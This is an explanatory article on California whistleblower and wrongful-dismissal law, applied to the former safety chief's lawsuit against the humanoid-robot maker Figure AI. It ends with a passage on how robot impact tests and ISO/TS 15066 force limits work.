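# Whistleblower and wrongful-dismissal lawsuits over safety testing at AI and robotics companies

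## How a retaliation lawsuit over safety testing works

In 2025 and 2026, former employees of companies that build humanoid robots, autonomous aircraft, chatbots and self-driving cars sued their old employers over safety testing. They allege that the company cut, ignored or bypassed a test, that they objected, and that the company then dismissed or otherwise punished them. Such punishment is retaliation if the law protects the objection. Other employees took similar grievances to regulators or to the public. Most of the lawsuits are undecided, so much of what outsiders know about them comes from complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit and set out the plaintiff's allegations.

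In a retaliation lawsuit, the court has to decide why the employee lost the job. Whether the robot or chatbot was dangerous matters only indirectly, and the employee can win without proving that it was. The rules below are California's, which govern the claims in the suit against the robot maker Figure AI.

### At-will employment and its exceptions

Most employees in the United States work "at will", meaning either side may end the job at any time. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 2430. Wrongful Discharge in Violation of Public Policy* (2025), a model jury instruction, includes a court's summary of the rule, under which an employer may dismiss an at-will employee "for no reason, or for an arbitrary or irrational reason", but not for an unlawful one.

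An engineer therefore has no claim just because her dismissal was unfair. If her manager fired her because he disliked her, or because he mixed up two sets of test results, the firing was probably lawful. She can sue only if the dismissal falls under an exception that judges or legislators have made.

The judge-made exception to at-will employment goes back to *Tameny v. Atlantic Richfield* (1980), in which the California Supreme Court allowed employees to sue for damages when a dismissal violates fundamental public policy. This claim, called wrongful discharge in violation of public policy, typically covers employees fired for refusing to violate a statute, carrying out a legal duty, exercising a legal right, or reporting a suspected violation of an important statute.

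The public policy behind a wrongful-dismissal claim must come from a constitution, a statute, or a regulation that a statute authorizes. It must also be fundamental, benefit the public at large, and have existed when the dismissal happened. A judge, not a jury, decides whether a policy qualifies. These requirements are partly meant to let employers find out in advance which dismissals will make them liable. They can be awkward for people who test new kinds of machine, because an engineer has to name the law that supports her claim and can't rely on the general idea that companies ought to test what they sell.

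The statutory exceptions are in the state's Labor Code. Figure AI's former head of product safety sued under sections 1102.5 and 98.6 of that code and also claimed wrongful discharge, according to *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), by the French law firm DDG. Lawyers combine claims like these because each has its own test of causation and its own remedies.

### Which reports the law protects

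Section 1102.5 is California's general whistleblower statute. As worded in the California Legislature's *Protected employee conduct* (2023), it bars an employer from retaliating against an employee for disclosing information that she has "reasonable cause to believe" reveals a violation of a statute, rule or regulation. Lawyers call this disclosure the protected activity.

The employee can report to a government agency or within the company. An internal report counts only if it reaches someone with authority over her, or another employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The ban also covers an employer that retaliates because it believes she has reported something or may do so.

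Under the clause of the statute that matters most to safety staff, the protection applies "regardless of whether disclosing the information is part of the employee's job duties". Without it, a company could argue that a test engineer who reports a failed test is only doing her job and so is not a whistleblower. The people most likely to find a safety problem would then have the weakest protection for reporting it.

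The employee's belief must be reasonable, but it does not have to be correct. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 4603. Whistleblower Protection* (2025) collects several rulings that clarify this standard. Under these rulings, she does not have to cite a particular law in her report, and the report can qualify even if the company already knew about the problem. Her motives are irrelevant, so a report written out of spite can qualify. She may also report unlawful conduct by a contractor.

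But the employee's report has to concern a suspected violation of the law. Section 1102.5 does not protect a disclosure of policies that the employee merely thinks unwise or wasteful, and a claim over testing can easily fail on this point. "We need two more weeks of tests" is an engineering opinion, whereas "We skipped the test that the workplace safety rules require" is a report of a suspected violation. Real e-mails tend to fall somewhere between the two. The rulings on what makes a belief reasonable need separate discussion.

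Refusing to take part in an activity is legally riskier than reporting it. Section 1102.5 protects an employee who reports activity she reasonably believes is illegal. It also protects an employee who refuses to participate, but only if the activity would actually break the law, which the judge decides. An engineer who refuses to sign a doubtful test certificate therefore has no claim based on the refusal alone if the judge finds that signing it would have been legal.

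The statute also lets employers enforce confidentiality rules for trade secrets and act against employees who break them. Test data from an unreleased robot or model may well be a trade secret. If an engineer copies it or sends it outside the company, her employer could argue that it acted against her for breaking those rules, an argument it would not have if she had only reported the problem internally.

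Under section 6310, an employer may not punish an employee for an oral or written complaint about unsafe working conditions, even if she complains only to the employer. Section 6311 protects an employee who refuses work that would violate a safety standard and create "a real and apparent hazard" to her or her colleagues, according to the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Laws that Prohibit Retaliation and Discrimination*. Because both sections concern workplace safety, they fit a robot that might strike the people working beside it much better than a chatbot that might harm its users.

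None of these claims for reporting a problem requires proof that the product was dangerous. The worker-safety organization Worksafe notes that under section 6310, the employee needs a reasonable, good-faith belief that the workplace is unsafe but need not show that it actually is. The judge-made claim has a similar standard. In *Green v. Ralee Engineering* (1998), the California Supreme Court held that "reasonably based suspicions" of illegal activity suffice. Whether a robot later passes every test or injures somebody does not by itself decide the claim, but test results help show what a competent engineer could reasonably have thought when she made the report.

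### Punishment and money

The employee must next show that her employer took an adverse action, meaning one that materially affected the terms or conditions of her work. Dismissal and demotion plainly qualify, and a resignation can count as a dismissal if the employer forced it. Minor slights that would only anger or upset an employee do not count, so the two sides may dispute whether the smaller acts that often come first qualify, such as a manager treating her coldly or not inviting her to a design review.

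She must also prove harm. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. VF-4602. Whistleblower Protection*, a model form for jury verdicts, has separate lines for past and future losses, including lost earnings and mental suffering. Section 1102.5 adds a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per employee for each violation, paid to the employee. The court may also order the employer to pay a winning employee's reasonable legal fees. Employers objected to the fee provision. *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025), by the employer-side law firm Seyfarth, reports that critics argued it would encourage employees to sue instead of settling, but the Legislature was not convinced. Section 98.6 provides for reinstatement and lost wages. In the Figure AI suit, the plaintiff also asks for punitive damages, which punish the employer instead of compensating the employee.

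### Who has to prove the reason for the dismissal

The two sides usually disagree most about causation, which is whether the company fired the employee for reporting a safety problem such as a skipped test. Few managers put that reason in writing, and most could cite some fault in almost anyone's work instead.

For years, many California courts decided retaliation claims with a three-part test from *McDonnell Douglas v. Green*, a 1973 federal discrimination case. The employee made an initial showing of retaliation. The employer then offered a legitimate reason for the dismissal, and the employee had to prove that this reason was a pretext, a cover for the real one. An employee who had missed some deadlines could easily fail the last part.

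In 2003, after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, the California Legislature wrote a different test into section 1102.6, but some courts kept using the old one. In 2022, a unanimous state Supreme Court ended the confusion in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc.*, in an opinion by Justice Kruger.

Wallen Lawson, who brought the case, looked after the products of PPG, a paint manufacturer, in Lowe's home improvement stores. He said his supervisor had told him to tint slow-selling paint to shades no customer had ordered, so that Lowe's would have to sell it at a deep discount and PPG could avoid buying it back. Lawson complained twice to the company's ethics hotline and told the supervisor he would not do it. PPG investigated and told the supervisor to stop, but left him in charge of Lawson. Lawson was also missing sales targets, his evaluation scores had dropped, and PPG had put him on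 a performance improvement plan. It later fired him for failing to meet the plan's goals. A federal trial judge applied the three-part test and ruled for PPG without a trial, because Lawson could not show that the company's reason was a pretext.

Kruger held that this was the wrong test. Section 1102.6 has two steps. First, the employee must show by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning more likely than not, that her protected activity was a contributing factor in the dismissal. The burden then shifts to the employer, which must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her for lawful, unrelated reasons even if she had not made the report. The Judicial Council of California explains "clear and convincing" as "highly probable" in its model jury instructions.

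A contributing factor is any factor that, alone or together with others, tends to affect the outcome of a decision. People often act from several motives at once, but the old test, Kruger explained, came from a time when courts generally presumed that an employer had one true reason, lawful or unlawful, and tried to find out which it was. Under section 1102.6, an employee can concede that the company's complaint about her work was genuine and still pass the first step if she proves that retaliation was also a motive. Bad timing or a clumsy dismissal is not itself a violation.

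In the second step, the employer must prove that it would have dismissed the employee anyway "at that time", under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 4604. Affirmative Defense* (2025). Having a legitimate reason is therefore not enough. If the employee's record might have led to dismissal in six months, but the company dismissed her three weeks after her report, it still has to explain why it acted so soon.

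PPG warned that such a low initial burden of proof would send too many meritless claims to trial. Kruger replied that employers could raise their defence before trial, and that anyone who thought the standard too easy to meet should ask the Legislature to change it. The ruling settled which test applied but did not decide whether PPG had retaliated. In February 2022 the federal appeals court returned the case to the trial court to reconsider under the right standard, according to the National Law Review's *California Supreme Court Ruling Affords Whistleblowers Greater Protection from Retaliation*.

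The judge-made claim of wrongful discharge in violation of public policy has a stricter standard. The unlawful reason must be a "substantial motivating reason" for the dismissal, not just a contributing factor, so an employee could in principle win under section 1102.5 and lose this claim on the same facts.

### The 90-day presumption

Since January 1, 2024, section 98.6 has created "a rebuttable presumption in favor of the employee's claim" if an employer takes a prohibited action within 90 days of the protected activity. A rebuttable presumption is a conclusion that the court draws until the other side answers it.

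The presumption is in section 98.6, not section 1102.5, although summaries of the law often confuse the two sections. Section 98.6 also forbids retaliation for conduct that falls under the Labor Code chapter containing section 1102.5. A whistleblower can therefore use the presumption by adding a claim under section 98.6, as the plaintiff in the Figure AI case did.

*SB 497 (Smallwood-Cuevas)* (2023), the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, explains the intended effect. An employee normally needs evidence linking her report to her dismissal. Within the 90 days, the law presumes that link, and she has to show only that the employer knew of her protected activity and then acted against her. The employer must then produce evidence of a legitimate reason, and if it does, the employee has to show that the reason is a pretext. The committee gives the example of a worker whose employer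 catches her stealing the day after she exercises a legal right. The presumption applies to her, but the employer can easily rebut it.

It is not entirely clear how much the presumption shifts to the employer. The committee sometimes wrote of shifting the "burden of proof", which would require the employer to persuade the court, and sometimes of a "burden of production", which requires the employer only to produce evidence. Its account of the next steps also follows the old three-part test, which *Lawson* had rejected for section 1102.5 claims the year before. The safest reading is that the presumption gets the employee past the first showing of causation, but she should not count on it to win the case. It does not turn an engineering opinion into a protected report, or prove that the employer knew of the report or that the employee suffered any loss.

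The legislator who wrote the bill wanted it because just over 90 percent of retaliation claims before the state's Labor Commissioner were dismissed. She thought this was largely because workers had to prove a motive while the employer held most of the evidence. A coalition that included the California Chamber of Commerce answered that courts already considered timing, and that 90 days could mean little if, for example, the employee had received a raise in between. Both points seem fair. An employee fired on the ninety-first day can still sue, but she has to prove that the dismissal was retaliation without the help of the presumption. The short interval is still part of her evidence.

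### An invented case

Suppose a company makes warehouse robots. On March 3, a test engineer emails her manager that the team skipped the emergency-stop test before letting staff work beside a new model, and that she believes this breaks the state's workplace safety rules. Twenty days later, the company dismisses her, citing poor performance. She sues under sections 1102.5 and 98.6 and for wrongful discharge.

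| Question under section 1102.5 | Who must prove it | How firmly | Likely evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did she make a protected report? | The engineer | More likely than not | The March 3 e-mail; the safety rules; what she knew about the test |
| Did the company take adverse action? | The engineer | More likely than not | The dismissal letter |
| Was the report a contributing factor? | The engineer | More likely than not | The 20-day gap; her manager's messages; her earlier reviews |
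| Would the company have dismissed her on March 23 anyway? | The company | Highly probable | Warnings from before March 3; its treatment of colleagues with similar records |
| Did she suffer harm? | The engineer | More likely than not | Lost pay; evidence of distress |

Her claim under section 98.6 starts with an advantage on the third question. Because 20 days is well within the 90-day period, she can begin by showing that her manager read the e-mail and that the company then fired her. The company will answer with its records of her performance, and she will then need evidence of her own.

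If the records are real, she missed two deadlines in January and her manager complained about it at the time. But if the manager also wrote to a colleague on March 5 that she was "making trouble over the e-stop thing", a jury could conclude that both the deadlines and her raising the e-stop issue contributed to her dismissal. Under the old three-part test she might well have lost, since the stated reason was genuine. Under section 1102.6 she has carried her burden, and the company must show that it is highly probable it would have fired her on March 23 over the deadlines alone. A draft dismissal letter from late February would be strong evidence for the company. Its case would be weaker if she received a good annual review that month or if a colleague missed four deadlines and kept his job.

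Her wrongful-discharge claim is weaker on these facts. If the jury decides that her employer fired her mainly over the deadlines, and that the e-mail was only a minor reason that settled the decision, the report may have been a contributing factor without being a substantial motivating reason.

Suppose the company runs the skipped test in April and the robot stops perfectly. That would barely hurt her case, because she did not have that result in March. Her case would be much weaker if she had written only that the test schedule was "too aggressive for my taste". She could then lose on the first question, and nobody would need to consider the manager's motives.

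### From complaint to verdict

An employee can file a retaliation claim with the Labor Commissioner, in most cases within one year of the punishment, or sue in court. Some employees cannot get a jury trial because their contracts require arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides the case outside court. A court case starts with the employee's complaint, whose allegations nobody has tested yet. News reports that repeat an allegation, such as one about a robot's strength or a deleted safety feature, do not confirm it.

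The company's first move is often a motion to dismiss, which California's state courts call a demurrer. The judge assumes that the employee's factual allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a violation of the law. A defendant can sometimes move a suit from state to federal court, where the complaint must allege enough facts to make the claim plausible. In *Doherty v. Asurion UBIF Franchise, LLC* (2023), the employer moved a suit with section 98.6 and wrongful-discharge claims to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, and a week later asked the judge to dismiss all five claims. In the invented engineer's case, the judge would assume that the team skipped the test and that her manager resented the e-mail. If the company loses the motion, the case continues, but the judge has not yet found that any of this happened.

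The two sides then request documents from each other and question witnesses under oath, a stage American lawyers call discovery. In a dispute over testing, this can matter more than any earlier stage because the company holds most of the test logs, performance reviews and managers' messages. A judge may rule on what each side has to hand over, but does not yet decide who is right.

Next the company may ask for summary judgment, a ruling without trial. The judge now looks at the evidence instead of taking the complaint's allegations as true, but does not choose between believable witnesses. If the evidence leaves a real dispute about a fact that matters, the case goes to trial. PPG argued that the old three-part test should still apply at this stage, but Kruger held that the two steps of section 1102.6 apply here, as they do at trial. Under the old test, an employee might have to prove that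 retaliation was in effect the company's only reason before she could reach a jury, even though at trial she would only have to prove that it was one of the reasons.

Employers do still win at this stage. Sacramento County dismissed an administrative analyst, according to *Terminated Employee Cannot Bring Whistleblower Retaliation Claim to Trial*, an article from SHRM, an association for human resources professionals. A California appeals court applied the *Lawson* test and ruled for the county because it had undisputed evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. In *Han v. Pfizer*, a federal case that the law firm Proskauer described, the drug company won summary judgment after dismissing a compliance employee for performance, although he had evidence of protected internal reports. A well-documented performance problem can therefore end a case before a jury hears it, even under a test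 that favours employees.

At trial, the judge explains the law and the jury decides "what the facts are in this case" (Judicial Council of California, July 2026 supplement). The judge also decides some questions, including whether an activity the employee refused to join would have been illegal and whether a public policy is fundamental enough to support a wrongful-discharge claim. The jury decides the remaining elements of the claim, then the employer's defence, and then any damages.

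A jury verdict may not end the case. CalChamber's *Good Faith Mistake in the Law Still Supports Employee's Retaliation Claim* describes a lawsuit in which a jury found that a company had retaliated against an employee who complained about pay disparities. The trial judge then cut the award because the employee had been mistaken about what the equal pay law covered. The employee had to appeal to establish that an honest mistake about the law could still support his claim.

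## Figure AI: the safety chief's lawsuit over humanoid robots

Robert Gruendel ran product safety at Figure AI, a California company that builds humanoid robots, for just under eleven months before it fired him on September 2, 2025. He sued on November 21 in the federal court for the Northern District of California, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). Ngo (2025) reported in *Engineer says he was fired after warning Figure AI’s robot could* that investors had valued the company at $39 billion two months before the lawsuit, about fifteen times its value in early 2024.

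The account of those eleven months comes from Gruendel's complaint, which journalists and lawyers have quoted at length. Figure told CNBC that the allegations are "falsehoods" that it will "thoroughly discredit in court".

### October 2024 to spring 2025

Gruendel had worked on robot safety for more than twenty years, including at Amazon, when Figure offered him a job in August 2024. Executives told him then that safety was a top priority, according to *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* (2025), a blog post based on the complaint. He started on October 7. Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots* reports his allegation that in his first week he found "no formal safety procedures, incident-reporting systems, or risk-assessment processes for the robots". It also reports that the only other person responsible for worker safety was an outside contractor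 whose experience was in chip manufacturing.

An incident-reporting system mostly counts near misses, in which a robot could have hit someone but didn't. Without such a system, each engineer knows only about the near misses she saw, and the company can't tell whether near misses are becoming more common.

Brett Adcock, Figure's founder and chief executive, and Kyle Edelberg, its chief engineer, approved a safety roadmap. But Gruendel alleges that they also "expressed a dislike of written product requirements", and that he told them this was abnormal in machinery safety. Written requirements specify what the robot must do, such as how quickly it must stop, so that testers can later check whether it does.

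Early in 2025 Adcock asked Gruendel what it would take to put the robots in people's homes. Gruendel worried about how strong they were and how unpredictable the AI controlling them was. He wrote another roadmap for home use, published it inside the company and called a meeting about it, which Adcock skipped. He sent Adcock a shorter version and got no reply. Landymore reports in *Whistleblower Says He Was Fired for Warning Execs That New Robot Could* that Gruendel's regular safety meetings with Adcock went from weekly to every two weeks, then monthly, then quarterly.

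Gruendel spoke well of his employer in public. In January 2025 he announced on LinkedIn that Figure was setting up a center for the safety of humanoid robots, which heise covered in *Figure AI establishes center for the safety of humanoid robots*. On June 30 he praised the company's "safety-forward approach" in a post about its battery. Figure's lawyers could quote both posts against him, but this would help their case only modestly, since a safe battery does not make a robot's arm safe and safety managers rarely criticise their employers on LinkedIn.

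### The roadmap shown to investors

In the summer of 2025, Gruendel presented a safety roadmap to investors. He alleges that the roadmap contributed to their decision to invest, and that Edelberg then removed much of it. Gruendel told the company's leaders that the downgrade "could be interpreted as fraudulent".

Published accounts differ on when Figure made the cuts. Landymore puts them before the impact tests that Gruendel ran in July. According to *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*, Figure waited until the funding round had closed. The new valuation became public in September, but a round can close before a company announces it. The order matters because a company may change a plan that it meant to follow when it presented the plan to investors. But if Figure's executives had already decided to drop the plan when they presented it, or knew that they would, investors relied on something false.

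The blog post also says the complaint accuses executives of defrauding investors. Gruendel's quoted words are more cautious, and he is not suing for fraud. The three claims DDG lists all concern his dismissal.

### The last five weeks

In late July Gruendel measured how hard the Figure 02, or F.02, could hit. He calculated that it delivered more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. In a review the next day, the company's vice president of growth told him he was getting a raise of $10,000 a year and praised his "continued growth and impact at Figure". *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* dates the review to July 29, five weeks before the dismissal.

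After the raise, Gruendel wrote to Adcock on Slack that the robot could inflict "severe permanent injury on humans". He alleges that Adcock did not answer. Gruendel then told Edelberg that Figure had to take "immediate action to distance personnel from the robots".

According to the complaint, a robot also malfunctioned and punched a refrigerator, narrowly missing an employee who was standing next to the robot. The punch left a "¼-inch deep gash" in the refrigerator, in the complaint's words, which Gizmodo and Landymore both quote. *Figure AI's Robot Cover-Up*, an article on the site Stork.AI, mostly gives the depth incorrectly as three quarters of an inch, but gives it as a quarter in one passage. Gruendel alleges that on another occasion a robot came within two feet of kicking a person in the head.

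Because Figure had no system for recording injuries and near misses, he created a survey in which staff could report them anonymously. Some employees took their concerns directly to him instead. If those employees testify, they could confirm that he was passing on concerns others shared, and could establish what he knew when he wrote his warnings.

Gruendel also wanted a certified emergency stop (E-stop), a control that halts a machine at once, for the robots that staff worked beside. To certify one, an assessor checks it against a published standard, which usually covers how it behaves when another part fails. Gruendel alleges that Figure cooperated at first and then largely abandoned the effort. In August he discovered that the company had removed a safety feature from the F.02 because Edelberg "did not like the aesthetic appearance" of it. Nobody responsible for safety had approved the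 removal, according to DDG's summary of the complaint. Neither Gizmodo nor Landymore identifies the feature, so its importance is hard to judge. It could have been a padded cover or a sensor that detected people, for example.

Gruendel alleges that the company reduced his authority from mid-August. The vice president who had praised him in July fired him on September 2, days after Gruendel's most detailed written warnings.

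### Two reasons for one dismissal

Gruendel alleges that Figure told him he was being fired because of a "change in business direction". In November, after he sued, a spokesperson gave CNBC a different reason, saying the company had fired him "for poor performance".

Courts treat such a change as possible evidence of pretext. In *Washington v. Garrett* (1993), the Ninth Circuit held that "fundamentally different justifications" can create a factual dispute for trial, because they suggest that neither is the true one. The Ninth Circuit is the federal appeals court whose rulings bind the court hearing Gruendel's case. People who know why they did something normally give the same reason each time, so if an employer changes its reason once a lawsuit begins, a jury may suspect that it is looking for whichever one will work best.

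An employee who proves that an employer's stated reason was false does not automatically win. The California Supreme Court warned in *Guz v. Bechtel National* (2000), an age-discrimination case, that an employer may conceal its real reason and still not have acted for an unlawful one. Figure might, for example, have fired Gruendel because he and Edelberg disliked each other, and cited a change of direction to avoid hurt feelings. Gruendel therefore also needs evidence that connects the firing to his reports. He can point to the timing of the dismissal and the identity of the people he reported to.

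How much the shift in explanations helps him depends on the claim. Under section 1102.5 he does not have to prove pretext, but the two explanations could still help him show that his reports contributed to the dismissal. They would hurt Figure more when it tries to prove that it would have fired him anyway, because its lawyers would first have to choose which reason would have led it to do so. Discrediting both explanations matters more for the wrongful-discharge claim because that claim has a stricter standard of causation.

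Figure can answer that its two reasons are compatible. The Ninth Circuit rejected a mechanic's argument about shifting reasons on that ground in *Nidds v. Schindler Elevator* (1996). A company that turns from factories to homes might want a different kind of safety chief, and might also think its current one was doing badly at the new task. Managers may also use a phrase like "change in business direction" to soften the news and avoid an argument in a dismissal meeting, while a spokesperson answering a public accusation has less reason to be polite.

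Documents could help test that answer. If the direction of the business changed, there should be plans or emails about the change, and it would help to know whether Figure abolished his job or hired someone else for it. If his performance was poor, there should be complaints about it from before he sent the warnings. The July review is a serious problem for Figure, which would have to explain what went wrong in five weeks, or why it gave a raise to an employee who was already failing.

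The raise also helps Figure because it suggests that Gruendel's safety reports did not bother his managers much. He had been making them since his first week, nine months before the raise. Courts sometimes draw a similar inference when the manager who dismisses an employee had recently treated him well. The inference makes most sense in discrimination cases, where the supposed bias would have existed all along. It is weaker here, because a manager who approved a raise could still come to resent a later warning. Much therefore depends on whether the August messages went further than the earlier ones, and on whether the people who decided to fire him had read them.

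Figure's first explanation for the dismissal could also work against it. If the new "business direction" meant moving into homes faster with fewer safety requirements, and Figure dismissed Gruendel because he kept objecting, the stated reason would be hard to separate from the alleged retaliation.

### Workers, customers and investors

All three of Gruendel's claims arise under California law, which the federal court will apply. His internal reports concern three groups of people, each covered by a different body of law. For some reports, it is easier than for others to identify a rule he could reasonably have thought Figure was breaking.

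| Internal report | People at risk | Claims it could support | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| No incident reporting or risk assessment, October 2024 | Workers | Section 1102.5; wrongful discharge | Almost eleven months before the dismissal |
| Executives' dislike of written requirements | Workers and customers | Section 1102.5, weakly | May be an engineering opinion |
| Roadmap for home robots, early 2025 | Customers | Section 1102.5; wrongful discharge | The danger lay in the future |
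| Cuts to the roadmap shown to investors, summer 2025 | Investors | Section 1102.5; wrongful discharge; perhaps section 98.6 | The plan may have been sincere when Figure showed it |
| Warnings after the impact test, July and August 2025 | Workers | All three | Whether staff were actually exposed |
| E-stop certification and removed safety feature, August 2025 | Workers, later customers | All three | Whether any rule required either one |

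The warnings about workers are the strongest. California requires nearly every employer to keep a written injury and illness prevention program, with procedures for identifying hazards, investigating injuries and training staff. An engineer who finds no formal safety procedures at a robot company has good reason to suspect a violation, even if a suitable document later turns up. The message to Edelberg about moving people away from the robots is also strong, because it described a present danger to Figure's own staff and asked him to remove it. That message falls well within the 90-day period in which section 98.6 presumes retaliation, and any report Gruendel made on or after June 4 is also within that period.

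His warnings about customers have less legal support. A warning that a robot this strong would be unsafe in a kitchen with a child may be good engineering advice, but if Figure had not yet sold a robot for the home, it is hard to say which rule the company was breaking. In *Green v. Ralee Engineering*, an aircraft-parts inspector who lost his job could base his claim on federal safety regulations for the parts he inspected. Gruendel would need to find a comparable rule for household humanoids, or argue that a more general one covers them.

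A safety risk to customers can also be a risk to workers. Landymore notes that Figure announced in November 2025 that its F.02 robots had completed eleven months at a BMW plant in the United States. The customer was a carmaker, and the people nearest the robots were employees protected by workplace safety law. A warning about risks to a factory customer may therefore be legally stronger than the same warning about risks to a family.

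Gruendel's report about investors does not depend on how much force the robots can exert. Section 1102.5 covers suspected violations of federal as well as state law, and the ban on securities fraud applies to private companies such as Figure. Gruendel had unusually direct knowledge because he had presented the roadmap himself. But his phrase "could be interpreted as fraudulent" might mean that the company was deceiving its investors, or only that the cuts would look bad if they became public. The rest of the message, and what Figure had promised about keeping to the plan, would help a jury decide which he meant.

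### Two federal routes and their limits

Federal law also protects some safety reports, but its two most obvious provisions would each have covered only part of what Gruendel reported, and neither is among the claims DDG lists.

Section 11(c) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act, the main federal law on workplace safety, forbids employers from punishing employees for complaints about health and safety at work. The Department of Labor interprets it to cover good-faith complaints made to the employer as well as to the government. Under that interpretation, it would cover warnings about the safety of Figure's staff, but not those about families or investors.

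An employee must complain to the department's Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) within 30 days of the punishment, by which time many people have barely found a lawyer. Gruendel's deadline was October 2, 2025, seven weeks before he sued. Most courts have read the law to mean that only the department, which investigates the complaint, can sue the employer. If it decides not to, the federal claim is effectively over. The department also applies a stricter causation test than section 1102.5 does, requiring that the employer would not have fired the employee without the safety complaint.

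The other provision is section 219 of the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act, which Congress passed in 2008 after a series of recalls of toys with lead paint. It protects employees of companies that make, import, distribute or sell consumer products. An employee may report to the employer, the federal government or a state attorney general, and needs only a reasonable belief that the company has violated a law or rule that the Consumer Product Safety Commission enforces.

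Its procedure favors employees much more than section 11(c) does. They have 180 days to complain to OSHA, so Gruendel had until the beginning of March 2026. The test of causation is the same as under California's section 1102.6. If the department has not made a final decision after 210 days, the employee can start over in federal court and ask for a jury. Even if Gruendel had complained to OSHA on the day he was fired, the 210 days would have lasted until March 31, 2026. Unless the department had ruled before he sued in November, he could not have included this claim in that lawsuit, though he could have asked to add it later.

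Gruendel's difficulty would be showing that the law covers Figure's robots. It defines a consumer product broadly, as an article made or distributed for people to use in places such as home or school, or in recreation, but excludes articles that consumers don't customarily buy or use. A robot on a car assembly line doesn't meet that definition. A robot that Figure was designing for kitchens is more likely to qualify, and Adcock's question about homes would be useful evidence of what the company intended. But a manufacturer's duty to tell the commission about a dangerous defect applies to products already distributed in commerce, so the statute gives employees less help if they warn about a dangerous prototype before the company starts selling it.

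### Status of the lawsuit

As of December 6, 2026, news coverage of the case had reported no answer or counterclaim from Figure, and no ruling, settlement or trial date. Modern Robotics' *Leader spotlight* (2026), a profile of Adcock published that day, still covered the lawsuit.

The case may have progressed without press coverage. A federal defendant normally has 21 days after being served to respond to a complaint, or 60 if it waives formal service, so Figure has probably filed something. The parties could also have settled privately or moved to arbitration. Figure's only publicly reported answer to the allegations is still the statement it gave CNBC in November 2025.

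## What robot impact tests measure and what the Figure numbers can show

Gruendel's complaint, as quoted by Gizmodo, alleges that in the July 2025 impact test the F.02 moved "at super-human speed" and hit with a force "twenty times higher than the threshold of pain". He also estimated from this test that the force was more than twice that needed to fracture an adult skull. Neither Gizmodo nor Landymore gives the force, the robot's speed or the body part the instrument represented. The two claims can still be checked against each other, because researchers have published pain limits and fracture forces.

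### How testers measure a blow

In an impact test, the robot hits an instrument that stands in for part of a human body. The instrument has a spring, a force sensor and a pad that imitates soft tissue. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guide from Germany's statutory accident insurers, lists a spring for each body region. Compressing the skull's spring by one millimetre takes 150 newtons (N), while the abdomen's takes only 10. A newton is about the weight of a small apple. A stiffer spring stops the robot over a shorter distance, which raises the peak force. IFA, the insurers' research institute, publishes a table for converting readings taken with a spring that does not match the body region.

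The tester fixes the instrument in place so that the results are repeatable, drives the robot into it and records the force at least a thousand times a second. A filter then removes vibrations faster than 100 cycles a second. The tester also measures pressure, the force on each square centimetre. A padded forearm and the corner of a metal gripper may hit with the same force, but the corner concentrates it on a much smaller area. Under DGUV's guide, a robot fails if it exceeds either the force limit or the pressure limit.

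The result also depends on how long the contact lasts. In clamping, the robot traps a hand or an arm against something solid and keeps pressing. In a free impact, the body part recoils and the force lasts a fraction of a second. People tolerate more force in a short blow. The international limits for contacts shorter than half a second are generally at least twice the clamping limits (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, 2026).

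Some accidents fit neither description. If the robot at Figure had hit the employee instead of the refrigerator, it might have pinned them against the door, but only for an instant. *ISO/TS 15066: How Different Interpretations Affect Risk Assessment* (2022) describes four ways to interpret the rules for such a contact.

### Where the limits come from

The limits are in ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in 2016 for industrial robots that share a workspace with people. It covers 29 points on the body, in twelve regions. ISO revised its main safety standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, in 2025 and included the same limits in an annex of part 2, according to Zanella and colleagues. The revision also applies the term "collaborative" only to particular uses of a robot, not to the robot itself, since even an arm that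 moves gently is dangerous when it holds a blade.

The pressure limits come from a University of Mainz study in which researchers pressed a probe against 100 adults until each began to feel pain. ISO adopted the third quartile of the results, so about three quarters of the volunteers would already have felt pain at the limit. According to DGUV, the force limits come instead from a review of 180 publications and mark the onset of injuries too slight for the lowest grade of a standard medical injury scale. If Gruendel compared his reading with ISO's force limits, his "threshold of pain" was a threshold for very slight injury.

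Other researchers have since measured the force at which a blow starts to hurt. Behrens and Pliske (2019), in *Human-Robot Collaboration*, describe swinging a weighted pendulum at volunteers and raising its speed until they said "stop". The volunteers wore sleep masks and headphones playing nature sounds so they would not tense up before the blow. For a blunt blow to the forehead, the pain thresholds ranged from about 10 N to 486 N. The third quartile was about 130 N, the same as ISO's force limit for the forehead. For the temple, the third quartile was about 80 N.

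Their pressure results differed sharply from those from Mainz. They proposed a clamping limit of 30 N per square centimetre for the jaw muscle, compared with 110 in the Mainz results, and doubted that the Mainz limits represented people's pain thresholds. A result given as a multiple of "the threshold of pain" is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester specifies which threshold was used.

ISO's doubled limits for short impacts don't apply to the head. The limit is 130 N for the forehead and 65 N for the face, however brief the blow. DGUV tells designers to keep the robot away from people's heads, even under foreseeable misuse, and to measure head contact where they can't fully rule it out.

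Pain is also a poor guide to the danger of a head impact, because sudden acceleration can injure the brain while barely marking the scalp. Crash researchers assess that risk with the Head Injury Criterion, which uses the head's acceleration instead of the contact force. The criterion is easy to misapply. Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger point out that two early attempts to apply it to robots entered the acceleration in metres per second squared instead of multiples of gravity, which made the input almost ten times too large.

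### Calculating the force from the speed

Engineers can estimate the force of a free impact with a simple model in ISO/TS 15066:

F = v√(μk), where 1/μ = 1/m(robot) + 1/m(body part)

- F is the peak force, in newtons.
- v is the speed at which the robot and the body part approach each other, in metres per second.
- k is the stiffness of the body part, in newtons per metre.
- m(robot) and m(body part) are effective masses, in kilograms, meaning the mass that actually takes part in the collision.
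- μ is the reduced mass, which combines the two.

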